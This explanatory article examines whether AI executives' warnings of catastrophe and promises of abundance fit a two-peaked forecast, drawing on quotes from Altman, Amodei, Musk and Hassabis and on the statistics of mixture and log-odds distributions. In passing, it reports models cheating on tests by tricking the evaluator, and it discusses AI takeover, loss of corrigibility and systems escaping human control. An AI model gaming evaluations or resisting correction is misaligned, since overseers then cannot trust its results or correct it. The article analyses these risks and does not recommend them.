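# Bimodal forecasts of advanced AI, and whether they reconcile warnings of doom with promises of abundance

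## The apparent contradiction and the proposed answer

Several leaders of artificial intelligence companies warn that the advanced AI they are developing may kill or ruin humanity, but also promise that it may end most scarcity and disease. One proposed explanation is that their forecast is bimodal, or two-peaked, meaning that they expect the future to turn out either extremely well or extremely badly and think a middling result unlikely. If so, the warning and the promise are compatible, because each describes one of the two outcomes they consider plausible.

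OpenAI's policy statement *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that people could live much better than they do today in a world of "widely-distributed abundance". Two paragraphs later, it says that the company treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us", as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*. In a passage quoted by ITPro, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, wrote that most people underestimate both the upside and the risks.

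Most of the public first encountered this apparent contradiction in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Within days Amodei and Altman were both calling for slower development, as ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts. Many people wanted to know why anyone would race to build something that its own builders think could destroy everyone. Before that question about conduct comes a narrower one about belief, which is whether a person can coherently expect both ruin and plenty from the same technology.

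### The terms

The forecasts mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some definitions, such as the one in Fortune (2026), also include adherence to human values. This is a further requirement because an AI could faithfully serve an owner who wants something terrible.

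Catastrophe here means human extinction or an equally permanent loss, including one that people survive. For example, *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence takes power from humanity and creates a nearly worthless future, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Abundance means a future in which AI has ended most material scarcity and most disease.

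A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI leading to catastrophe. People often quote the number without specifying the event, the date or the assumptions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the usual meanings of "doom". Hubinger's figure was for extinction within ten years. Amodei's figure of 25%, given in September 2025, was for things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. Because the two figures are for different events, comparing them doesn't establish which man is more pessimistic.

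The remaining terms come from statistics. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and these probabilities add up to one. A peak, or mode, is where outcomes are more probable than those on either side. The expected value is the average of all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose catastrophe scores 0 and abundance scores 100. A forecaster who gives 20% to a score of 0, 5% to a score of 50 and 75% to a score of 100 has a two-peaked forecast with an expected value of 77.5. A second forecaster who is certain the score will be 77.5 has the same expected value but no reason to warn of extinction or promise an end to scarcity, so a listener can learn almost nothing from the average about whether a forecaster is frightened.

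### The answer in four claims

The proposed reconciliation runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI will be powerful enough to produce either catastrophe or abundance.
2. Which of the two will occur is uncertain.
3. Little probability lies between them.
4. A warning of catastrophe and a promise of abundance can therefore describe the same forecast.

The claim about power is already controversial. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three schools. Members of one, which the paper calls the replacement doctrine, deny the claim. They expect AI to take over much of people's current work, perhaps nearly all of it, while states and markets continue. Some are very optimistic about this and others are gloomy, but none expects extinction. OpenAI's statement describes a similar division between people who see AI as a "normal technology"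 comparable to the printing press or the internet and people who expect superintelligence to spread at unprecedented speed.

Among those who accept that superintelligence could be so powerful, the uncertainty is largely about alignment. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance" school, whose members think that the first country or company to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming military and economic superiority, and an "extinction" school, whose members think that humanity will lose control of it. The two camps largely agree about how capable the technology will become and how soon, but they disagree about whether anyone will learn to control it in time. A person who is unsure which camp is right about control has reason for both fear and hope. "Uncertain" in claim 2 means only that neither extreme has a negligible probability, not that the two are equally likely.

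A forecaster might give 10% to catastrophe, 20% to abundance and 70% to a wide range of mixed results, such as faster growth alongside mass unemployment, or better medicine under harsher governments. Most of the probability is in the middle, yet the forecaster can say without contradiction that AI might kill everyone and that it might end scarcity. The conclusion in claim 4 therefore follows from the first two claims, and claim 3 is not needed to show consistency.

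Overstatement can produce a real contradiction. Catastrophe and abundance exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. Someone who puts catastrophe at 25% can put abundance at 75% at most, and contradicts himself if he calls it certain. Amodei's figures add up to exactly 100%, with a 25% chance that things go very badly and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Read literally, they leave no chance of an outcome in between. However, he gave them on a conference stage when asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated, and he may simply have been splitting the future into bad and good.

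The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has given a serious warning that does not rely on claim 3. In testimony to Canadian members of parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca, he described some scenarios as fantastically good and others as terrible, and spoke of human extinction "and many things in between". He asked for public investment to reduce uncertainty about the future, which makes sense whatever the shape of the distribution.

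### The disputed claim

Claim 3 makes the forecast two-peaked. An informal version of it circulates among people who discuss AI risk online. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* summarises it as a story in which someone soon builds an immensely powerful AI, and either the builders have solved alignment and something close to utopia follows, or they have not and everyone dies. The resulting distribution of the future's value has one peak near 0% of what is possible and another near 100%. The essay rejects this picture and predicts a future more like the present, a compromise among many parties. One reason it gives is that weaker AI systems will have changed the world, and probably toughened it, long before any system could seize control.

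MacAskill and Assadi define a precise version of this idea, which they call Dichotomy. It says that the value of the future is very strongly bimodal, with probability clustered near zero and at some high value, and little in between. Unlike claim 3, Dichotomy also requires that nothing anyone does can move the outcome outside the two clusters. And it concerns all the difference that intelligent life from Earth will ever make to the universe, whereas claim 3 could be about the next fifty years. A person could therefore accept claim 3 as a forecast about AI and still reject Dichotomy.

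They trace the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories". Much practical advice depends on whether they do. If the future has only two possible levels of value, only the chance of reaching the higher one is worth changing, but if there are many levels, people can also do good by improving the futures in which humanity survives.

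MacAskill and Assadi separate these two effects with a formula. The benefit of an action is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe times the value a surviving future would have had without the action, plus the change in that value times the new probability of avoiding catastrophe. Their test case is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but whose more authoritarian control would permanently lower the value of the future by 5%. If a surviving future would otherwise be worth 100 and bioterrorism is the only threat, the added safety is worth 1 and the lower quality subtracts 5. The world government therefore makes things worse by 4, though someone who considered only the probability of catastrophe would favor it.

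One of MacAskill and Assadi's arguments against Dichotomy is the case of a dictator who comes to rule a permanently stable world. The resulting society could be anything from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wants. Defenders of Dichotomy need to explain why such a ruler would end up at one extreme or the other. They usually suggest that any civilisation above a certain moral threshold will drift towards the best available form. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the dictator might learn what is good and not care. This seems right, but it shows only that intermediate futures are possible, not how probable they are, and a two-peaked forecast allows for some of them.

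An economic model makes it easier to see how much a forecaster must believe in order to leave the middle nearly empty. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the future with four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives at all. The second, p₂, is the chance that AI then takes over. The last two, p₃ and p₄, cover failures of alignment and of corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to let people correct it. Without transformative AI the world gets more of the same. With transformative AI but no takeover, it may get faster growth that falls short of an explosion. A takeover by an AI that is both aligned and corrigible brings what they call cornucopia, and every other takeover brings extinction or permanent disempowerment:

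p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The probability of cornucopia is p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄). When it is added to p(doom), the terms for alignment and corrigibility cancel, leaving p₁p₂. In this model, the two extremes together are therefore exactly as probable as a takeover by transformative AI, and the middle has the remaining probability. A forecaster who gives 80% to the arrival of transformative AI and 80% to a takeover after it arrives has put 64% on the extremes and 36% on the middle. Raising both figures to about 95% would reduce the middle to about 10%. The model is coarse, and its assumption that only a takeover can bring cornucopia is open to question. Still, it shows that confidence that transformative AI will arrive and take over makes the middle unlikely, and that uncertainty about alignment does not.

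### Consistency, good grounds and sincerity

Even if the reconciliation works, it shows only that someone could consistently believe both the warnings and the promises. Whether the evidence supports the forecast and whether a particular executive believes it are separate questions.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* states that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom) and no historical record to draw on, so estimates rest on theoretical argument and personal judgement. Axios points out that when AI researchers say 10% among themselves, they can mean that they are enormously uncertain about something new, while the public hears a measured failure rate, like the odds of a plane crashing. With so little evidence, the estimates may be too low or too high. Interviewers seldom ask for a probability of abundance, but that forecast has no better record behind it than the warning of doom.

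People who doubt that the warnings are sincere usually point to money. Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies was real and "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answers that the fear can be real and still work as marketing. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering enormous stock market listings, and that investors at that price want the most powerful technology in history. Talk of extinction therefore helps to sell the product, whether or not the speaker intends it to. This is a good argument that the warnings are useful to the companies, but it is not evidence that the speakers disbelieve them, and Serazio does not claim that it is. Such fears are also much older than the AI industry. ABC7 notes that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control.

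In September 2026, Altman told a reporter that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Four days later, he told the same reporter that there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* argued that the statements didn't contradict each other and that OpenAI needed people to believe both. It needed them to believe the optimistic statement because public opinion was turning against AI, and the warning because a company that warns about its own products is harder to regulate. If that is right, Altman was consistent, but a listener can't infer his motives from that, because a careful salesman would be consistent too.

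Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sets aside the question of what the executives believe. She argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and salvation draws attention away from harms that already exist, including the effects of data centres and the military use of AI. She is criticising the industry's talk, but her argument also bears on claim 3. These harms are neither catastrophe nor abundance, so a forecaster who assigns almost no probability to outcomes between the two has to explain why they won't persist, perhaps on a much larger scale, once AI is far more powerful.

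## What AI leaders have said about the best and worst outcomes

Most of the well-known statements in which AI executives mention both catastrophe and abundance are spoken answers from conferences and interviews. A speaker who says AI could do enormous good and enormous harm may mean that the future will almost certainly be very good or very bad, which is a bimodal forecast. The speaker may mean only that both extremes are possible, with no view on how likely a middling outcome is. Or the speaker may expect the good and the harm in the same future, such as cures for most cancers in a country with mass unemployment.

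Someone could truthfully say that AI has an even chance of doing great good and an even chance of doing great harm while holding any of several different forecasts. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 50% chance of doing harm worth −100. If exactly one of the two always happens, the total is either 100 or −100, and the forecast has two peaks. If the benefits and the harm are independent, the total is 100 a quarter of the time, −100 a quarter of the time and 0 half the time, so the middle is the most likely result. If either both happen or neither does, the total is always 0.

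Benefits can't offset extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy them. Unemployment, surveillance and inequality can exist alongside abundance, so a listener has to know which harm the speaker means.

### Altman's best and worst cases

In January 2023, Connie Loizos of StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, asked Sam Altman about the best and worst cases for AI. In the excerpts printed in Smoking Robot's *14 Highlights From Sam Altman's Interview*, he called the best case "so unbelievably good" that he found it hard to imagine. He could picture AI systems helping to discover more in one year than humanity had in 70,000, probes exploring the whole universe, and "unbelievable abundance". He said that describing the good case makes "you sound like a really crazy person". He also thought it important to mention the bad case, which he described as "lights out for all of us".

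Altman immediately turned to a different danger, saying he was "more worried about an accidental misuse case in the short-term" and that it was not as if the AI "wakes up and decides to be evil". The excerpt is ambiguous about what the misuse would involve, since it quotes him describing a case where "someone gets super powerful". Video Highlight's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)*, a summary of the recording, interprets this as someone getting hold of a very powerful AI system. Either way, misuse does not belong only to the "lights out" case, because its consequences could range from a disaster that society recovers from to a permanent loss.

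According to the same summary, he still said that nobody could overstate the importance of safety and alignment work. He distinguished the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, from ordinary safety engineering because he thought the stakes were so high and irreversible situations were easy to imagine.

Altman gave no probabilities in this exchange and did not mention outcomes between the extremes. He was asked for the best and worst cases, so he would have described extremes whatever his forecast. His answer therefore shows that he thought both were possible, but not how much probability he placed between them. Other parts of the interview suggest that he expected something less stark. He predicted that the arrival of AGI would be "much blurrier" and more gradual than people thought, and he wanted companies to release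 weak systems early so that society had time to adjust. He also hoped for several AGIs, so that no single organisation would become too powerful. A gradual arrival and a spread of power do not rule out either extreme, but they would give people more opportunities to correct mistakes, which makes a mixed result easier to imagine.

### Amodei's percentages

Amodei has put numbers on his view since at least 10 July 2023, when he spoke at a *Fortune* technology conference in Utah. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that, when asked about existential risk, he sorted his worries by when he expected them. He said bias and misinformation were already present. Within a couple of years, as models improved at science and engineering, he expected people to be able to use them to do "very bad things" that had not been possible before. Later still, systems that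 could act in the world might become too autonomous to stop or control, and he placed existential risk at the extreme end of that concern.

The interviewer, Jeremy Kahn, then asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. "My guess is that things will go really well," Amodei replied, but he saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". The figure can't refer to everything he had just listed, because some of it was already happening. It could refer to extinction, or to any serious misuse or loss of control. He also didn't say that everything in the other 80% or 90% would go really well, and a person could give the same answer while thinking a middling outcome fairly likely.

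The statement closest to a two-peaked forecast came on 17 September 2025, when Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark appeared at the Axios AI+ DC Summit. Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom), and Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". Because the two figures add up to 100%, this is a stronger claim than the one in Utah.

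The difference between Amodei's two conference answers, given two years apart, may only reflect which end of a range he had in mind, rather than growing pessimism. Axios noted at the time that he had already given 25% on earlier occasions, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports his estimate as a range of 10% to 25%.

Journalists have disagreed about which outcomes Amodei's bad 25% includes. Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted his phrase more broadly, to include badly misused AI and threats to the systems that society depends on. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* applied the figure to job losses and security risks. Amodei's words do not settle the question, but including job losses is hard to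 reconcile with the rest of what he said.

He had predicted months earlier that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Windows Central's account of the conversation adds that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. He said at the summit that this outcome wasn't certain (Axios, *Washington's next big debate*, 2025), but in January 2026 he said he stood by the prediction. Suppose he put the chance of such losses at 60%. At most 25 of those 60 percentage points could belong to futures that go very badly, so at least 35 would have to belong to futures that include mass job losses and still go "really, really well".

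His proposals at the summit fit that reading, because they assume a much richer world with many people out of work. He suggested helping workers adapt, though he conceded that retraining has limits, and he expected that the government would have to provide for people during the transition. He also proposed taxing AI companies, because he expected "an unprecedented amount of wealth creation".

Among the other dangers discussed in the conversation, Windows Central lists risks to national security and newer models that cheat on tests by writing programs to trick the evaluator. VandeHei asked whether Anthropic feared creating a monster. Clark said the company worried about this a lot and had therefore invested in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to find out what its models' motivations are. Cheating on a test is a nuisance unless it is a sign of something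 worse, such as hidden motivations that could contribute to a catastrophe.

Amodei is sometimes quoted as saying that there is "not much space" between the good and bad outcomes. This would be the clearest statement of a bimodal forecast by the head of any AI company, but the phrase does not appear in the reports of the summit by Axios, Windows Central or TechRadar. Without it, the case that his forecast is bimodal rests on two round numbers.

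### Amodei's two axes

In January 2026, Amodei described opinion about AI using two axes, how big its effect will be and whether that effect will be good or bad, and placed himself in both of the "big" quadrants. The two axes are useful because people usually sort commentators only by the second, into optimists and pessimists. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to end civilisation agree that its effect will be big, and both disagree with someone who expects an effect comparable to the smartphone's.

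He explained the connection that month at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in a discussion with Demis Hassabis called "The Day After AGI". According to Versolexis's transcript, he said that his view had not changed and that AI would do wonderful things because it would be "incredibly powerful". He said it would help cure cancer, might help eradicate tropical diseases, and would help people understand the universe. "But there are these immense and grave risks," he continued, according to the Forum's transcript. He added that people could address the risks and that he was "not a doomer".

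His list of dangers was longer than the one he gave in 2023. He asked how people would keep control of highly autonomous systems smarter than any human, stop individuals from using AI for bioterrorism, and prevent misuse by states, particularly China and other authoritarian governments. He also mentioned worker displacement and dangers nobody has thought of yet, which he suspected might be the hardest to deal with.

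The two axes classify effects, and a single future can contain big effects of both kinds, so they do not amount to a two-peaked forecast. Amodei described such a future in another interview at Davos, which Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026) summarises and dates to 20 January. He expected the economy to grow very fast while many people were unemployed or underemployed and wealth was very unequally shared, a combination he thought had no precedent. He thought everyone would eventually accept that the government needed to intervene in the economy, because wealth inequality, relative to the size of the economy, had already exceeded that of America's Gilded Age in the late nineteenth century. If this mix of good and bad were his whole forecast, it could have a single peak, somewhere in the middle.

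He made a similar point about politics in an interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, which Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO* transcribes. He said AI inherently favors curing disease and economic growth, but he worried that it may not inherently favor liberty. A rich and healthy population could therefore live under a dictatorship, which would meet this article's definition of abundance even though few people would choose it.

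Amodei also told Douthat that in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on the benefits of AI, he had wanted to describe a dream of how things could go well, but said, "I don't know how likely it is". In his later essay on the dangers, he similarly describes it as a picture of a civilisation that has already dealt with the risks. His most detailed account of abundance therefore describes something he hopes for, and readers who treat it as a prediction are assuming a probability he did not give.

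The same interview ended with a remark that could count as evidence for or against a bimodal forecast. Douthat read out the end of the poem that gave the essay its title, in which machines watch over people who no longer have to work, and said it sounded like a dystopia. Amodei answered that the poem was open to several interpretations and wondered whether the distance between "the good ending and some of the subtle bad endings" might be relatively small. He compared it to the choice of whether to eat a particular fruit from a tree in a garden.

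If he meant that a small decision can lead to one of two very different futures, the remark supports a two-peaked forecast. But he may have meant that some bad endings closely resemble the good one. Douthat's reaction to the poem illustrates how two people can disagree about whether the same comfortable, supervised future belongs near the top of the scale. On the second interpretation, there are endings between the extremes, and where they fall depends partly on the values of the person judging them.

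### Musk and Hassabis

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, has put the risk from AI at about 20%. Axios reports this as both "around" 20% and "as high as" 20%, so it could be a best estimate or an upper limit. Axios also doesn't specify whether he meant extinction or something milder. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is for extinction.

In July 2025, after the release of Grok 4, Musk said of advanced AI, "Most likely it'll be good." He had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. "Most likely" suggests a probability above 50%. If the chance of a good outcome were 55% and the chance of doom 20%, the remaining 25% would belong to outcomes that are neither. A higher chance of a good outcome would shrink that remainder, but "good" could mean anything from moderately better living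 standards to the end of scarcity. Musk's remarks are consistent with a bimodal forecast, but he did not state one.

In June 2025, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that AGI would allow humanity to colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). At Davos seven months later, he was more guarded about timing and gave AGI five to ten years, but he still expected people to be "exploring the stars". He also said that AI was definitely not going to be "a normal technology", and that he wanted it to cure diseases and find new sources of energy.

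He spoke longest on that stage about problems that would come with success. Even if developers get everything technically right, he said, "we may be in a post-scarcity world" that lacks the institutions to distribute its new wealth fairly. A bigger question for him was where people would find the meaning and purpose that many now get from their jobs. He was optimistic that they would find new answers, and noted that people already make art and do extreme sports for reasons other than money. Someone who gave catastrophe no probability could still worry about these problems.

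However, Hassabis does worry about worse outcomes. At Davos he said that systems able to improve themselves without a human in the loop carried risks, and that "a slightly slower pace" might help society get the transition right. By July 2026 his language was more urgent. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him on the need to use a "precious window before AGI arrives". In November he discussed the subject again with the investor Reid Hoffman on the podcast *Masters of Scale*. A Chinese-language summary, 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), reports that he finds self-improving AI frightening and thinks AI's main purpose should be to advance science and medicine. As a summary in another language, it is good evidence of his general attitude but not of his exact words. He does not give a probability for either the best or the worst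 outcome in any of these statements.

### Sorting the statements

The table classifies each statement by the most that its wording supports.

| Speaker and date | The good | The bad | What the statement asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2023 | "Unbelievable abundance" | "Lights out for all of us" | Both extremes are possible |
| Amodei, July 2023 | A guess that things "go really well" | 10–20% chance that AI "will go wrong" | Both extremes are possible |
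| Amodei, September 2025 | 75% "really, really well" | 25% "really, really badly" | Two peaks, if taken literally |
| Amodei, January 2026, on the two axes | Big good effects | Big bad effects | Both extremes are possible |
| Amodei, January 2026, on the economy | Very fast growth | High unemployment and inequality | Good and bad arrive together |
| Musk, 2025 | "Most likely it'll be good" | About 20% chance of doom | Both extremes are possible |
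| Hassabis, January 2026 | A possible "post-scarcity world" | Unfair distribution and a loss of purpose | Good and bad arrive together |

Amodei's statements fit all three descriptions, but he need not have changed his mind or contradicted himself. He could believe there is a 25% chance of something like a loss of control or a catastrophic attack, and a 75% chance that humanity avoids it and becomes very rich. Within that 75%, he could expect a long struggle over jobs, wealth and political freedom, which some countries would handle much better than others. Such a forecast has only two outcomes for whether humanity avoids catastrophe, but it could include a wide range of outcomes for how good life is afterwards. The percentages he gave at the summit don't indicate how wide that range would be.

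## When a forecast really has two peaks

Amodei gave a 25% chance that the future goes badly and a 75% chance that it goes well. A forecast with two such categories does not necessarily have two peaks, because its shape also depends on how widely outcomes vary within each category.

Statisticians describe the shape of a forecast with a probability density, a curve over all possible outcomes. The area under the curve between any two outcomes is the probability that the result falls between them, and the total area is one. The height at a point shows how tightly the forecaster has packed probability around it, but isn't itself a probability. A density has two peaks if it has two high points with a dip between them. Some curves with two peaks still have most of their probability between the peaks, so the claim that AI will bring either ruin or plenty also requires that there be very little probability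 in the dip.

### When two scenarios make one peak

People often reach a two-peaked forecast by imagining two scenarios, one in which developers solve alignment and one in which they fail. If forecasters are unsure how good or bad each scenario would be, they can draw a bell curve for each, scale each curve by the probability of its scenario, and add the two. Statisticians call the result a mixture.

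Suppose both curves are normal distributions, or bell curves, with the same standard deviation, σ. About two-thirds of a normal curve's probability lies within one σ of its mean. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the mixture has two peaks only if the means are more than 2σ apart. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, trace this rule to 1904 and give a short proof. A normal curve bends downward, like a dome, within one σ of its mean and upward, like a bowl, further out. If the means are more than 2σ apart, the point halfway between them is more than one σ from both, so both curves bend upward there and so does their sum. By symmetry the sum is also level at that point, so the point is the bottom of a dip between two peaks. If the means are less than 2σ apart, both curves bend downward at the halfway point, which is then the top of a single peak.

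Schilling and colleagues found that the combined heights of men and women in their twenties, taken from an American health survey, form a curve with one peak. Many statistics textbooks use human height as their example of a two-peaked distribution because men and women have different averages. In the survey, the men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations of a little under three inches. With that much spread, two peaks would have required a gap of about 6.1 inches instead of 5.2.

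The same thing can happen to a forecast of AI. Someone might score the future from 0 to 100 and expect a score of around 35 if alignment fails and around 65 if it succeeds, give or take 20 in each case. The means are only 1.5 standard deviations apart, so the mixture has a single peak at 50, even though the forecaster is certain that one of two very different things will happen. To get two peaks, the forecaster also has to be fairly confident about what each scenario would be like.

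Even a gap of more than 2σ may make little practical difference. At 2.2σ, the dip is less than 3% below the peaks. Schilling and colleagues calculate that a 36% dip requires a gap of about 3σ.

When the weights are unequal, the curves must be further apart to form two peaks, because the smaller curve sits on the slope of the larger one, and that slope can cancel out its rise. Schilling and colleagues put the threshold at about 2.4σ for weights of 40% and 60%, and about 2.7σ for 30% and 70%. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* (Ray and Lindsay, 2005) gives a general formula, which puts it at about 2.8σ for 25% and 75%, and about 3.3σ for 10% and 90%. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% therefore has to be more certain about what each scenario would look like, for their forecast to have two peaks, than someone who thinks the two are equally likely.

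*Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) offers a quicker test for two normal curves with the same σ. If d is the distance between the means in units of σ, and p is the smaller weight, there are certainly two peaks whenever

p × exp(d²/8) ≥ 1

If this condition holds, the curve is lower at the halfway point than at either mean, so the forecast must have two peaks. The condition is stricter than necessary, since it requires a separation of 4.3σ for a weight of 10%.

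### Three forecasts with the same p(doom)

On the same scale, from 0 for catastrophe to 100 for abundance, suppose that any score below 25 counts as bad.

Forecast A gives 25% to outcomes around 10 and 75% to outcomes around 85, each with a σ of 8. The means are more than 9σ apart, so it easily has two peaks. Its own mean is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 85, or about 66. But the forecast gives only a 3% chance of a score within five points of 66, compared with about 35% for a score within five points of 85. Anyone who planned for the average outcome would be planning for something that the forecaster considers very unlikely. (The two bell curves extend slightly beyond the ends of the scale, but cutting them off at 0 and 100 leaves the mean at about 66.)

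Forecast B is flat, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. It could belong to someone who feels unable to say anything about how AI will turn out.

Forecast C gives 25% to bad outcomes around 10, 50% to middling outcomes around 50, and 25% to very good outcomes around 90, each with a σ of 5. It has three peaks, and the tallest is in the middle.

| Forecast | Below 25 | 25 to 75 | Above 75 | Mean | Peaks |
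|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 9% | 67% | 66 | Two |
| B | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50 | None |
| C | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50 | Three |

All three forecasters would give the same p(doom) to within a percentage point, so that figure alone can't show that a forecast has two peaks. Asking for the mean as well would separate A from the other two, but B and C would still look identical.

The most useful extra question is how likely a middle outcome is. A would say 9%, while B and C would both say 50%. These answers don't distinguish B from C, because probabilities for three broad ranges don't show the shape of the curve within each range. But they do show that only A thinks a middle outcome is unlikely, which is the belief in dispute.

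### How the scale changes the shape

The number of peaks also depends on the scale on which the forecaster measures outcomes. The clearest example uses log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 75% gives odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% about 2.2, 99% about 4.6 and 99.9% about 6.9. For 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the log-odds are the same numbers with a minus sign. The same conversion works for any quantity between 0 and 1, including the fraction of its potential value that the future achieves.

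The log-odds scale has no ends, and converting it to the 0–1 scale compresses everything far from the centre. The step from 0 to 1 in log-odds becomes 0.50 to 0.73 on the 0–1 scale, while the step from 4 to 5 becomes 0.982 to 0.993, which is about twenty times narrower. That outer step still contains the same probability, but over a much narrower range, so the curve there has to be much taller.

Suppose a forecaster draws a normal curve on the log-odds scale, centred on zero, and then redraws it on the 0–1 probability scale. The original curve falls away from the centre, but the conversion squeezes the far parts of the log-odds scale into small intervals near 0 and 1, which raises the redrawn curve there. If the original is narrow, it has almost no probability that far out, and the redrawn curve has one peak at 0.5. If the original is wide, the squeezing outweighs the fall and a peak appears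 near each end. The curve changes from one peak to two when the variance, σ², passes 2.

The exact threshold comes from an equation in Frederic and Lad, in *Two Moments of the Logitnormal Distribution*. The redrawn curve is level wherever

log(x / (1 − x)) = σ²(2x − 1) + μ

where μ is the mean in log-odds. With μ = 0, the point x = 0.5 is always a solution, because both sides are then zero. At that point the left side has a slope of 4 and the right side, which is a straight line, has a slope of 2σ². If σ² is greater than 2, the line is steeper, so just to the right of 0.5 it rises above the left side. But the left side grows without limit as x approaches 1, so it must overtake the line again, and by symmetry the same thing happens on the other side of 0.5. This makes three solutions, with peaks at the outer two and a dip at 0.5. If σ² is 2 or less, the line never gets ahead, and 0.5 is the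 only solution.

With a variance of 4, for example, the peaks are at about 0.02 and 0.98, and each is nearly twice as high as the curve at 0.5. Yet 73% of the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so a forecast can have two peaks near the extremes even when middling outcomes are likely.

Small differences in the original curve can also change the number of peaks. *Logistic regression models* (2025) starts from the standard logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal curve and has a single peak at zero in log-odds. On the 0–1 scale it is flat. The paper suggests approximating it with a normal curve whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.3. Because this variance is greater than 2, the approximation has two peaks on the 0–1 scale, at about 0.05 and 0.95. Two forecasters whose curves look similar in log-odds could therefore disagree about whether the forecast has two peaks.

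Frederic and Lad warn statisticians about a related mistake. People who want to express ignorance often choose a very large variance in log-odds, but the result is a strong opinion that the answer is close to 0 or 1. Someone who knows little about AI could make the same mistake and end up with a forecast of ruin or plenty that comes entirely from the choice of scale.

A forecaster who gives a set of futures a 9% probability gives it 9% on every scale, even though the curve over that set may dip on one scale and peak on another. Statements about the probability of specific, well-described futures are therefore more reliable than statements about peaks.

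Whether a forecast of the future's value has two peaks can depend on how value is measured, and value has no agreed unit. Suppose a forecaster thinks that humanity will survive, and that the number of people who ever live good lives from now on is equally likely to be ten billion, ten trillion or ten quadrillion. If value is proportional to the number of people and the largest future scores 100, the other two score 0.1 and 0.0001. Those two are almost indistinguishable from extinction, so the forecast has one cluster near 0 and another at 100. If every thousandfold increase in population adds the same amount of value, the three futures are evenly spaced and the gap disappears. The forecaster has the same beliefs about what will happen in both cases, but a different view of what matters. The problem is greatest for MacAskill and Assadi's Dichotomy, which concerns everything that intelligent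 life from Earth will ever achieve, because that total could vary by many factors of a thousand.

Extinction is a single outcome with its own probability, so it remains a separate spike however anyone stretches or compresses the scores of the other futures. The peak at the top depends much more on the scale. Abundance is compatible with dictatorship, so if every abundant future scores 100, that peak exists partly because a free society and a comfortable tyranny get the same score.

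### One forecaster or two camps

A chart of many people's p(doom) figures can also have two peaks, but it shows how many people gave each answer, whereas one person's forecast spreads probability over possible futures.

A chart of a group's p(doom) estimates can have two peaks when the members' own forecasts don't, and vice versa. Suppose half of a group puts the chance of doom at 1% and the other half at 99%. The chart has two peaks, but each person is almost certain what will happen, and nobody needs to think both ruin and plenty are serious possibilities. If everyone in the group instead holds forecast A, which has two peaks, they all give a p(doom) of about 25% and the chart has a single spike.

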